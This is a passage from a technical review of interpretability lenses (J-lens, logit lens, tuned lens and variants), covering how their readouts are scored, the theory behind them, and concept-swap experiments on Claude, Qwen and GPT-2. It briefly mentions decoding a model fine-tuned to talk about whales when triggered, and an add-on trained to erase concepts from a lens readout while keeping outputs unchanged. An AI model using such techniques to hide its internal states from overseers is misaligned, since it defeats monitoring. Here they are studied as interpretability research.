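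Their measure is pass@k, the share of concepts that appear among the top k tokens at one or more layers. If "Mars" ranks 40th, 6th and 200th at three layers, it counts for pass@10 but not for pass@5. They plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. Because k is on a log scale, improving a concept's best rank from 100 to 10 counts as much as improving it from 10 to 1.

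The J-lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and associations, and substantial on the other four.

Pass@k has two weaknesses. It gives a lens a new chance at every layer, which disadvantages the tuned lens, whose top predictions often repeat the model's final prediction from one layer to the next. It also doesn't penalise unrelated tokens, so it doesn't measure how many of the other nine tokens in a top-ten list are meaningful. According to the review, many false positives are likely.

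In the example prompt where the model worked out 3² − 2, only the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" before "nine" and "seven". On the protein sequence and the face drawn in text characters, the logit lens gave mostly noise, while the J-lens gave a coherent series of concepts. The researchers picked these prompts to show the differences, but they say that the logit lens finds much of the same content and is very useful in practice.

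The J-lens helps most in the middle of the model. In the first third of the layers, its readouts are also mostly noise, and its token vectors are nearly perpendicular to the logit lens's. Between layers 38 and 58, on the scale from 0 to 100, the cosine between the two lenses' token vectors rises from near zero to about 0.7. Their top tokens still rarely match in these layers, and the J-lens most often shows concepts here that the logit lens misses. From layer 62 their readouts converge, and in the last few layers all three lenses show the next token. *U-Space* (2026), which builds a measure of uncertainty on the averaged Jacobian, reads each model at two thirds of its depth for this reason.

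The J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at matching the model's next-token distribution. Through most of the network, its KL divergence was higher than even the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable because they want to see what information the model is using, not which token it will output next. That is reasonable, since the matrix includes effects on much later words. But the mismatch makes the J-lens a poor tool for finding the layer at which a model's next-token prediction becomes fixed.

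### Which design choices matter

For Sonnet 4.5, the matrix maps to the next-to-last layer instead of the last one. Gurnee and colleagues found that this gave slightly better readouts, and that including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens. They suspect that the last layer mostly adjusts the next-token probabilities and adds little meaning.

They also tried blocking the gradients that pass through queries and keys. The matrix then includes what attention copies but not how a change in the hidden state would redirect attention. Removing the resulting vectors from the model had a larger effect than before, but the readouts didn't noticeably improve. Using the median instead of the mean made little difference, and leaving out the first few tokens, or the positions before punctuation, gave no meaningful improvement.

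The number of prompts matters surprisingly little. The J-lens already beat both other lenses with ten prompts, and increasing the number to 1,000 brought modest gains. According to the review, even one prompt gives respectable results.

The effect of later positions is more disputed. Gurnee and colleagues describe the results as fairly consistent across their variants, but the review interprets the same tests differently. The J-lens beat the logit lens only mildly when the matrix included just a hidden state's effect on its own position, so most of the J-lens's lead would come from later positions.

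The review's example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model retrieves facts such as basketball and Chicago before it reaches the words that determine which of them it will need. "Basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word but plausible a little later, so a lens that includes later positions gives it a higher score.

The review adds that, according to Gurnee and colleagues, a same-position J-lens looks clearly better than the logit lens in the late middle layers. Their measure would mostly miss this difference, because a concept counts as found if it shows up at any layer, and the logit lens often finds it at a later one.

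### Is the average Jacobian a regression?

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, connect the J-lens to linear regression. The researchers, who work at Alibaba, treat the average of the final hidden states from position t onwards as a function f of the hidden state h at position t. They prove that if h has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), then

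average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the matrix that least-squares regression would find with unlimited data.

The proof uses integration by parts to rewrite the average derivative of f as the average of the product of f and the negative gradient of the log-density of h. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, this negative gradient is Σ⁻¹(h − μ), which gives the covariance formula.

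Suppose h is one number and f(h) = h³. If h follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative is the average of 3h², which is 3. The regression slope is the average of h⁴, which is also 3. But if h is always −1 or 1, the average derivative is still 3, while the regression slope is 1, because the line passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1).

The review argues that Jacobians work better than regression because they leave out what the later layers infer. A regression predicts what the final state usually contains when the model represents basketball, so it also picks up everything the later layers infer from basketball. A Jacobian measures how the final state would change if the model represented basketball slightly more strongly, and the review reasons that such a small change doesn't trigger further inferences.

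This argument would fail if activations were Gaussian, because the average Jacobian would then contain the later layers' inferences exactly as much as the regression does. The argument works much better for concepts that are usually absent and occasionally strong. Suppose "Mars" has a strength of 10 at 1% of positions and 0 elsewhere. A later neuron adds max(0, strength − 5) to "red", and the residual stream carries "Mars" to the end unchanged.

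| | "Mars" in the readout | "red" in the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 10 | 5 |
| Average Jacobian | 10 | 0.1 |

The regression line for "red" runs from 0 at strength 0 to 5 at strength 10, so its slope is 0.5. The neuron's derivative is 1 at the few positions with Mars and 0 at all the others, so it averages 0.01. Both methods preserve "Mars", but only the regression gives much weight to the answer, "red", before the model has computed it.

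In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the Gaussian explanation because real hidden states have heavy tails, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the match is inexact for such data. On Qwen3-8B, they found that the errors from non-Gaussian activations and from nonlinearity both shrink in layers closer to the output. Their total error is only a rough measure because it adds an error in the predicted states to an error in the matrix, and the two have different units.

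The theorem also treats the final states as a function of one hidden state, although they depend on the hidden states at other positions too. Suppose a final state is h + c, where c comes from an earlier position and is higher by 0.5, on average, for each unit of h. The Jacobian with respect to h is 1, but regressing the final state on h alone gives a slope of 1.5, even if h and c are both Gaussian. In text about Mars, many positions contain information about Mars, so the slope from a regression on one of them also includes the effect of what attention copies from the others.

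### What explains the gap with the tuned lens?

Later positions can't explain the J-lens's whole advantage over the tuned lens. According to the review, a J-lens limited to the same position still slightly beats the logit lens on these prompts, and the logit lens beats the tuned lens.

The training objective almost certainly matters. Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens to match output probabilities, although the review describes it as a linear regression between hidden states. As shown earlier, this objective rewards a lens for showing "red" as soon as "red" is predictable. Yom Din and colleagues developed the method that uses regression. Apart from constant terms and the influence of other positions, the Gaussian theorem would make a J-lens limited to the current position equal to that method, not to the tuned lens.

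*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the difference between derivatives and regression matters in practice. A model's real hidden states fill only a thin part of the space available to them. Regression learns only from those states, whereas a derivative also measures how the output would change if a state moved off that part. In the example where h is always −1 or 1, a regression can't distinguish h from h³ because their outputs are identical, even though their derivatives at those points are 1 and 3.

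Mackey and colleagues removed from the Jacobian the directions that leave the region of real hidden states. They prove that if hidden states are sums of concept vectors, the remaining matrix maps each concept to the average output when it is present minus the average output when it is absent, which is close to what a regression would find. But the readouts became substantially worse than several controls, partly because the remaining effects cancelled out in the middle and late layers. The J-lens therefore seems to depend on information that no regression on real hidden states could supply, which makes the Gaussian theorem a poor explanation of its success. However, the removed directions are hard to estimate, and one of the two estimation methods was noisy in a small test model.

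Mackey and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this dependence allows the J-lens's readout to change arbitrarily without any change in the model's behaviour on real data. They then trained a small add-on to a model's weights that erased chosen concepts from the readout without changing the model's outputs.

A direct test would be to fit a regression from each hidden state to the average of the later final states and decode its output on the same six sets of prompts. If the regression produced "Mars" as often as the J-lens, the tuned lens's objective would explain most of the gap. If it produced "red" instead, the derivative itself would matter. Yan and colleagues provide the theory for this test, but their benchmark compares only versions of the J-lens.

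### What averaging keeps

Ostrow and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't need Gaussian activations. For a direction v in the hidden state, they split the length of J v into three factors:

‖J v‖ = magnitude × coherence across positions × coherence across contexts

Magnitude is the average size of the effect on the final states. The two coherence factors, each between 0 and 1, measure how much of that effect remains after averaging. If adding v changes the final state by (1, 0) in half of all contexts and by (0, 1) in the other half, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so the coherence across contexts is 0.71. If the effects are instead (1, 0) and (−1, 0), they cancel and the coherence is 0.

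The equation follows from the definitions, so it describes which directions the lens ranks highest but doesn't show that they are concepts. On new text, the J-lens's leading directions in four open models were more coherent than random ones. Ostrow and colleagues also trained small transformers to track several hidden variables at once, and correctly predicted the order in which the lens would rank them. In one set of runs, they varied how fast each variable changed from token to token. The predicted order matched the lens's ranking in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.

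The theory fits one of Anthropic's readouts. When Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting after being told to concentrate on citrus fruits, the J-lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". A topic that stays relevant for a whole passage has a similar effect at many positions, so it survives the averaging, while grammatical details that change with every word are mostly lost. To pick up such fast-changing information, Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that weight later positions by a wave instead of equally. They have tested it on their small models.

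### The replication on Qwen

For the review, the reviewer and two collaborators built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts. They had to write new test prompts suited to the model, and scored readouts by the harmonic mean of the concept's rank. This mean gives most weight to the best ranks, so ranks of 1, 2 and 1,000 average about 2.

The results for prompts in other languages and for spelling mistakes replicated. Associations scored poorly, but the reviewer counts them as a success because the test accepted only one answer per passage and related words ranked much higher than other words. The readout seemed to have a weak effect on multi-step facts, but a comparison with the final answers cast doubt on that result. The tests on rhymes and arithmetic failed, and the reviewer thinks mistakes in the experiment or a less capable model could be the reason.

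These results are mixed, especially since rhymes and arithmetic were two of the four sets where the J-lens had a large lead in Sonnet 4.5. The failures may be due more to the new test prompts than to Qwen, since Yan and colleagues found intermediate concepts in both sets in the much smaller Qwen3-8B. But they didn't run the logit lens, so their results don't confirm the J-lens's lead. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens did better on that model.

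Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does this mean". In the Qwen lens's readout, these tokens appeared at the ends of lines of poetry, on crossword clues and on gibberish, but much less often in Wikipedia articles. In one poem, "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. This pattern would be hard to see in Claude, because the ordinary J-lens can show only single tokens and an English vocabulary has none for this phrase. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* is one attempt to remove this limit.

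### Keeping only the strongest effects

The average Jacobian gives every pair of positions the same weight, although a few pairs account for most of the effect. Yan and colleagues measured each pair's strength by the squared size of its Jacobian and built new lenses for Qwen3-8B from selected pairs. The table shows the average number of layer and position combinations per prompt where the intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens.

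| Pairs used | Multi-step facts | Other languages | All six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.6 | 40.1 | 18.7 |
| Strongest 20% | 16.4 | 48.4 | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 15.8 | 47.4 | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 13.3 | 31.6 | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 13.3 | 33.6 | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 16.8 | 30.4 | 15.0 |

Keeping the strongest 20% raised the average by 18% but didn't help with multi-step facts. These lenses all come from the same 200 examples and one model, so the best cut-off may differ with other examples or models.

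The last two rows are relevant to the dispute about later positions. Using only the same position lowered the average by 9%, and nearly all the loss came from multi-step facts and other languages. The same-position version did better than the full lens on spelling mistakes. Later positions therefore seem less important in Qwen3-8B than the review found in Sonnet 4.5, although the two studies use different measures.

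### Changing the backward pass

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* keeps the averaging but replaces ordinary gradients with RelP's rules for normalisation and nonlinear functions. It also halves the gradient where an MLP multiplies two numbers, a and b, because gradient × activation would otherwise assign a × b to each factor, or twice the output in total.

The two smallest models tested, one of each architecture, showed no benefit. In all the others, the R-lens put the intermediate concept in the top ten more often, and the improvement grew with model size, up to the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The clearest changes were in early layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at "sushi" in layer 2 with the R-lens, compared with layer 14 with the J-lens. At "Jordan", "basketball" appeared in layer 4 instead of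 layer 20. Most of these concepts also appear in the J-lens in later layers, so the R-lens is mainly useful for finding when they arise.

Gurnee and colleagues infer from the unreadable first third of Sonnet 4.5 that concepts the model could put into words emerge only after those layers. The R-lens results suggest that some of the noise comes from the gradients instead. This evidence is inconclusive, because "Japan" at "sushi" could be a simple association that the model stores with the word. The R-lens also lacks part of the J-lens's justification, because the R-lens's matrix no longer describes the exact effect of a small change.

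As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster using similar backward rules, and adds up the eight matrices with fitted weights. The weights can be negative, and they are fitted so that the lens shows known intermediate steps, such as "heart" in a question about how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. The result is still one matrix per layer, but it depends on labelled examples, so doing well on similar questions is weaker evidence for the J++-lens than for the J-lens.

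Petrowitsch and colleagues' work on fine-tuned models is a more independent test, because the labelled examples are unrelated to the hidden behaviours. They decoded the weight changes at every layer of a model trained to talk about whales when triggered. The median rank of the best whale-related token was 48 with W_U alone, 7 with the J-lens and 2.5 with the J++-lens. When they combined the lists from all layers, the ranks were 28, 43 and 1. The J-lens did worst there because it raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers, so a token that recurs across layers in a J-lens readout isn't necessarily important.

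## Does a token in the readout take part in the computation?

A token can rank first in a readout without the model using it. Researchers test whether the model uses a token by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. Such experiments support many J-lens readouts in Claude models, but the evidence is weaker in the one open model with comparable tests.

Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". If "spider" shows up in a middle layer, a researcher might make any of three claims:

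| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| A lens can decode "spider" from the state | Apply the lens | "Spider" ranks near the top |
| The "spider" direction affects the output | Remove it, or add more of it | The prediction changes |
| The model uses this direction to answer this question | Replace it with the direction for "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |

A changed prediction isn't enough to support the last claim, because almost any large change to a hidden state disturbs the output. Such a change is much less likely to produce a 6 by accident.

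### Directions that matter to the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions that influence the tuned lens also influence the model. They define the influence of a direction v on a function f as

influence = average of KL(f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased))

Erasing v means setting the state's component along v to its average over a dataset. Their method, causal basis extraction, is to:

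1. find the direction whose erasure changes the tuned lens's output most
2. find the next most influential direction perpendicular to those already found, and repeat
3. erase each direction from the model's own hidden states at every position, and run the remaining layers
4. compare each direction's influence on the lens with its influence on the model.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89, and no direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model. The search takes a lot of compute because it finds one direction for every number in the hidden state, at every layer.

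They also tested whether the lens and the model respond in the same way to a change in the hidden state. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the part of a hidden state along the ten most influential directions with the same part from an unrelated text. The lens's probabilities and the model's changed in more similar ways at later layers. At every layer, the tuned lens matched the model somewhat better than the logit lens did.

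These results make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies mainly on information the model doesn't use, but they don't show that any individual token in the readout takes part in the computation. The erased directions may not represent concepts such as "spider". A lens that turns signs of Mars into "red" too early could also pass the test, because erasing the information about Mars would change both the lens's output and the model's. Some of the correlation may also arise because hidden states vary more along some directions than others, and erasing the directions with more variation changes the state more for both the lens and the model.

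### Swapping two concepts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* has a more specific test, in which Gurnee and colleagues exchange the amounts of two concepts in a hidden state. With the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" as the two columns of a matrix V, the swap is

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The two numbers in c are the amounts of each vector in the state, after accounting for the overlap between the vectors.

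Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "ant", and the state is (3.6, 0.8, 5). The state is 3 times the "spider" vector plus 1 times the "ant" vector, plus (0, 0, 5), so c is (3, 1). Swapping the amounts gives (2.8, 2.4, 5). The last number stays the same because both vectors have 0 there.

Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token position and let the model finish. For the spider prompt, the top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The top answer matched the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using logit lens or tuned lens vectors worked substantially less often.

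If many parts of the model read the same "France" vector, swapping that vector for another should change the answers to many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps produced the right new answer 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words.

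Swaps failed most often when the hidden state contained little of the original concept's J-lens vector. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them along directions that the J-lens misses. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the concept.

The J-lens has no vectors for names that span several tokens, such as Tchaikovsky and Beethoven. It has vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth", but swapping those doesn't work. So Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each full name by averaging the hidden states at the end of passages that lead up to it. Swapping these vectors changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German.

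### Removing concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses by removing each one's vector for the intermediate concept in multi-step factual questions. Removing the J-lens vector changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit lens or tuned lens vector. The comparison doesn't control for how much of the hidden state each removal takes away, so the larger effect could partly reflect a larger removal. The swaps are better evidence because a swap succeeds only if the model gives a particular answer.

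In a broader test on Sonnet 4.5, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid just deleting the answer. When they removed vectors across the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a passage were almost unaffected, while performance on translation and sonnet writing fell well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

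General damage to the model probably affects picking one of four letters less than writing a sonnet, so this contrast alone doesn't show that only some tasks need the J-lens vectors. A comparison on school maths problems partly avoids this problem. Removing the vectors harmed the model's performance much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered the same problems directly. That makes sense if the written steps replace intermediate results that it would otherwise have to keep in its hidden states.

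### The same token on different tasks

Whether the model uses a decoded token can depend on the question. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and asked several questions about each, swapping the J-lens vector for the passage's language with that of another language. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
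|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often for all the tasks, so the readouts alone give no reason to think that the model uses the "Spanish" vector to name an author but not to continue the text.

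In a second experiment, the readout didn't show the information the model used. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties didn't affect the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

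### Which part of a concept vector matters?

A concept's full representation may include much more than its J-lens vector. To estimate the full representation, Gurnee and colleagues saved the hidden state just before the model answered a "Tell me about" prompt for a concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated the result with a weighted sum of 16 J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. This sum accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance.

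They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and to name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item that wasn't among its ten most likely answers:

| Vectors used for the swap | New item among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The difference is large, but the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size. The J-lens part has 6% to 7% of the variance and therefore about a quarter of the full vector's length, so the remainder is normally almost four times as long. This comparison therefore doesn't measure how much each part contributes in an unmodified run.

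The remainder's 5% could still depend on the J-lens vectors if later layers detect the concept in the remainder and write it back along those vectors. To check this, the researchers held the relevant J-lens amounts at their original values at every position and layer, and the 5% fell to zero. That result was almost inevitable, because in the last layers a token's J-lens vector is nearly the same as its unembedding vector, so holding its amount fixed there also holds down the score of the word the model would have to output.

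A similar experiment on 90 two-step questions avoids this problem, because the answer is a different word from the concept being held fixed. The researchers estimated each intermediate concept's vector from other prompts that imply it, and split the vector in the same way. This time the J-lens part accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping it produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping pure J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of trials, or 6% when the J-lens amounts were held fixed. So the remainder has some effect on reasoning, but mostly, it seems, through the J-lens vectors.

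### Does the intervention only make the model say the token?

A J-lens vector is defined as a direction that makes a token more likely. If adding the vector for "Rugby" produces the answer "Rugby", this may therefore show only that the vector fits its definition. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* raises this objection to experiments in which the model writes a long text after an intervention. An intervention that makes the model write or avoid one word may change everything that follows.

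The objection applies to the sport experiment, but it doesn't explain the two-step questions, where replacing "spider" with "ant" produces "6". It also doesn't explain a rhyme experiment. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight". Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" also changed an earlier word, so that "the coming fight" became "the morning light".

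The strongest reply comes from an experiment in which removing a token's vector made the model more likely to output that token. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 descriptions that imply a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre for France. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" vector in late layers made "France" less likely in both cases, as the objection predicts. When they removed it in earlier layers, at about 38% to 54% of the model's depth, the model could still name France when asked to, but it answered "France" about five times as often when told to avoid it. An equally large change using another concept's vector had a much smaller effect. The model apparently uses the "France" vector in those earlier layers to determine which answer to avoid.

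### Does swapping the intermediate also swap the answer?

Even when the token in the readout differs from the answer, their vectors may be related. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general representation of "Frenchness" with the fact that the question is about a capital, and so reach "Paris" without first identifying France. A simpler possibility is that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" point in similar directions, so changing one partly changes the other.

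Suppose all the vectors have length 1, "France" and "Paris" have a dot product of 0.5, "China" and "Beijing" do too, and all other pairs have a dot product of 0. If the hidden state is 10 times the "France" vector, its dot product is 5 with "Paris" and 0 with "Beijing". Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changes these to 0 and 5, so the answer changes even though the model hasn't looked anything up.

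In this example, swapping "Paris" for "Beijing" directly also gives 0 and 5. If similarity between the vectors explained the results, the two swaps should work equally well at the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues tried both swaps at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. The reviewer finds this convincing, although the comparison covers only trials in which the swap succeeded.

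Arithmetic also suggests that tokens in the readout take part in the computation. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the J-lens shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers in Opus 4.5. Activation patching showed that each number affects the result at about the depth where the lens shows it. Similarity between vectors probably wouldn't produce that order on its own.

The reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B gave less favourable results. It measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new correct answer. On multi-step facts, swapping the intermediate concept seemed at first to have a weak effect, but swapping the answer turned out to work consistently better. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. If so, the objection is right about these Qwen results, even if the timing test answers it for Sonnet 4.5. Swaps replicated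 on prompts in other languages but not on rhymes or arithmetic, and swapping an item the model had chosen to name had a weak positive effect.

The reviewer's team also intervened on Qwen's Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean", which appear on ambiguous text. Removing these tokens' vectors from the state did little, but subtracting more of them than the state contained had a clearer effect. After the larger subtraction, the model no longer recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" and listed the health benefits of eggs. The reviewer expects plain removal to leave part of a concept behind, because a J-lens vector only approximates the direction the model uses. Subtracting more can make up for this, but it also amplifies the vector's errors. The team chose the prompts by hand and used the strongest change that left the text coherent, so this is only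 preliminary evidence that the model uses these tokens to interpret ambiguous text.

### Directions that act through later layers

A direction can affect the output even if the logit lens shows no readable tokens for it. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "Barcelona" and (0, 1, 0) for "Madrid". The logit lens gives the direction (0, 0, 1) a score of zero for both. But if a later MLP responds to this direction by adding (0.8, 0.1, 0), the final change is (0.8, 0.1, 1), and the logit for "Barcelona" rises by 0.8. This effect is indirect because it depends on the later MLP's response.

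Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, measured such effects for the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection. Each of these vectors belongs to a feature, which often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers commonly interpret a feature by applying the logit lens to its vector v, but the full effect on the logits of a small increase in the feature is

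W_U · [product over later layers of (I + J_MLP)(I + J_attention)] · v

leaving out normalisation. Each J is the Jacobian of one MLP or attention part. Multiplying out the product gives v itself, which is the direct effect, plus a term for every route through later components. The logit lens keeps only v, while Query Lens keeps everything.

To test the readouts, Lee and colleagues increased one feature at a time after 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. The table shows the share of these tokens that appeared in each method's top 25.

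| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1% | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.3% | 8.1% | 9.4% |

Query Lens did best on all four models, but it still missed about 85% to 91% of the tokens. One likely reason is that its formula describes a very small increase, while the test used increases large enough to change the predictions noticeably. The tuned lens was no better than the logit lens, perhaps because it was trained on whole hidden states instead of single feature vectors.

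A second version of Query Lens works backward from a feature to the input tokens that activate it. In GPT-2 small, its top 25 tokens included 39% of the tokens that activated the feature most strongly in real text, compared with 8% for the corresponding logit lens.

Indirect effects matter most far from the output. The next table shows results from the same output test for a different set of features in the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B. The middle column counts only the direct effect and effects that pass through a single later component.

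| Layer | Logit lens | One later component | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Near the output, the logit lens works best because the direct effect dominates and the extra terms mostly add noise. Those terms depend on the surrounding text. Lee and colleagues found that 89% of the squared size of a feature's effect on the final state varies with context at layer 7, compared with 20% at layer 22. At layer 7, the average effect is therefore only about a third as long as the typical effect, so any single token list for such an early direction leaves out most of what the direction does. This includes lists from the J-lens, which also averages over contexts.

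## How should token ranks be measured and compared?

Two researchers can apply the same lens correctly and still disagree about how well it works, because the result depends on which token they track, how many layers and positions they search, and how they summarise the ranks. For instance, researchers found more intermediate concepts with the J-lens than with the logit lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the J-lens did worse in a 2026 test on GPT-2 small and medium.

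### The J-lens on GPT-2

The tester wrote a new implementation of the J-lens. Its output was identical to the logit lens's when J was set to the identity matrix, and its derivatives matched the measured effects of small changes to the network to within one part in a million. A bug in the derivatives is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

For each of 60 new prompts, the tester recorded the rank each lens gave to the token that the model itself predicted next. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens had the better median rank at all 11 layers tested. Its medians were between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's were in the thousands in early layers and fell to between 5 and 38 only in the last two. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers. The tester counts the remaining layer as a tiny win for the J-lens, but the reported ranks, 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, slightly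 favor the logit lens.

The first lens was fitted on only 30 text sequences, and refitting it on 150 made little difference. Leaving out the start of each sequence mattered more. The J-lens's typical rank in early layers was 8,320 with every position included, 1,937 without the first 16 and 408 without the first 32, though it still did worse in the comparison at every layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that leaving out early positions hardly mattered for Sonnet 4.5, so the effect probably needs checking for each model.

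The tester also measured the log-probability that each lens gave to the tokens one to five places ahead. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens's log-probabilities were 8 to 9 lower at every distance, meaning the probabilities were 3,000 to 8,000 times smaller. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew with distance, from 5.0 for the nearest token to about 7.2 for the last three. All five gaps were smaller than in GPT-2 small, which contradicts the tester's conclusion that the gap widens with model size.

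The next-token result agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the J-lens to be the worst of three lenses on this measure. The test on later tokens is closer to their claim, because they built the J-lens to show what a model is disposed to say now or later. But log-probability also penalises overconfidence, and nothing in the J-lens's construction makes its probabilities accurate. Many of the next five tokens in ordinary text are also words like "of", not the concepts the J-lens is meant to find. Comparing the ranks of upcoming content words would have been fairer.

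Neither measure tests for intermediate concepts. Testing for them would require questions that GPT-2 answers correctly through an intermediate step, and there may not be many. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* advises matching the difficulty of the questions to the model for this reason. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so GPT-Neo, where it mostly fails, would be a better small model for testing whether the J-lens corrects for changing coordinates. The GPT-2 results are still a good reason not to use the J-lens for next-token predictions in small models.

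### A win from predicting commas

The tester then kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens's matrices and set the rest to zero. This version beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. However, only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts, and the top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries came from two coordinates that are known to take extreme values in GPT-2, whatever the text.

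A method that ranks common filler tokens highly can score best because the model's prediction is often a common token. Suppose token frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common token is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 tokens, a fixed list sorted by frequency would give the next token a median rank of about 170 without using the text. The bias in GPT-2's final normalisation raises common tokens in a similar way.

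A lens should therefore be required to outperform both another lens and a fixed list of common tokens. Counting how many different tokens the lens ranks first is an even easier check, and in this case it was enough to reveal the problem.

### Searching a heatmap

A 48-layer model and a prompt of 125 tokens produce a heatmap with 6,000 cells. If a readout were a random ordering of 50,000 tokens, a given token would be in its top ten with a probability of 10/50,000, or 0.0002. The chance of finding the token in at least one of 6,000 independent readouts is

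1 − (1 − 0.0002)^6,000 ≈ 0.70

so a researcher who searches the whole heatmap for "Mars" will probably find it even if the readouts mean nothing.

| Search | Chance of at least one false hit |
|---|---|
| One cell chosen in advance | 0.02% |
| One position, all 48 layers | 1% |
| All 6,000 cells | 70% |
| All 6,000 cells, any of five words | 99.8% |

Real cells aren't independent, because neighbouring layers share most of their hidden state. Suppose the 6,000 cells are 600 groups of ten identical readouts. The chance of at least one false hit falls to 11%, but each false hit now fills ten cells. A token that persists over ten layers looks much more convincing than a single hit, but in this example it is no stronger evidence.

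Tokens also differ in how often they reach the top ten. A common token, or one with a long unembedding vector, might be there in 1% of readouts, so a search of 6,000 independent cells would almost certainly find it. For a token that reaches the top ten once in a million readouts, the chance is 0.6%. The same hit can therefore be worthless as evidence for one token and strong for another, depending on how often each reaches the top ten on unrelated text.

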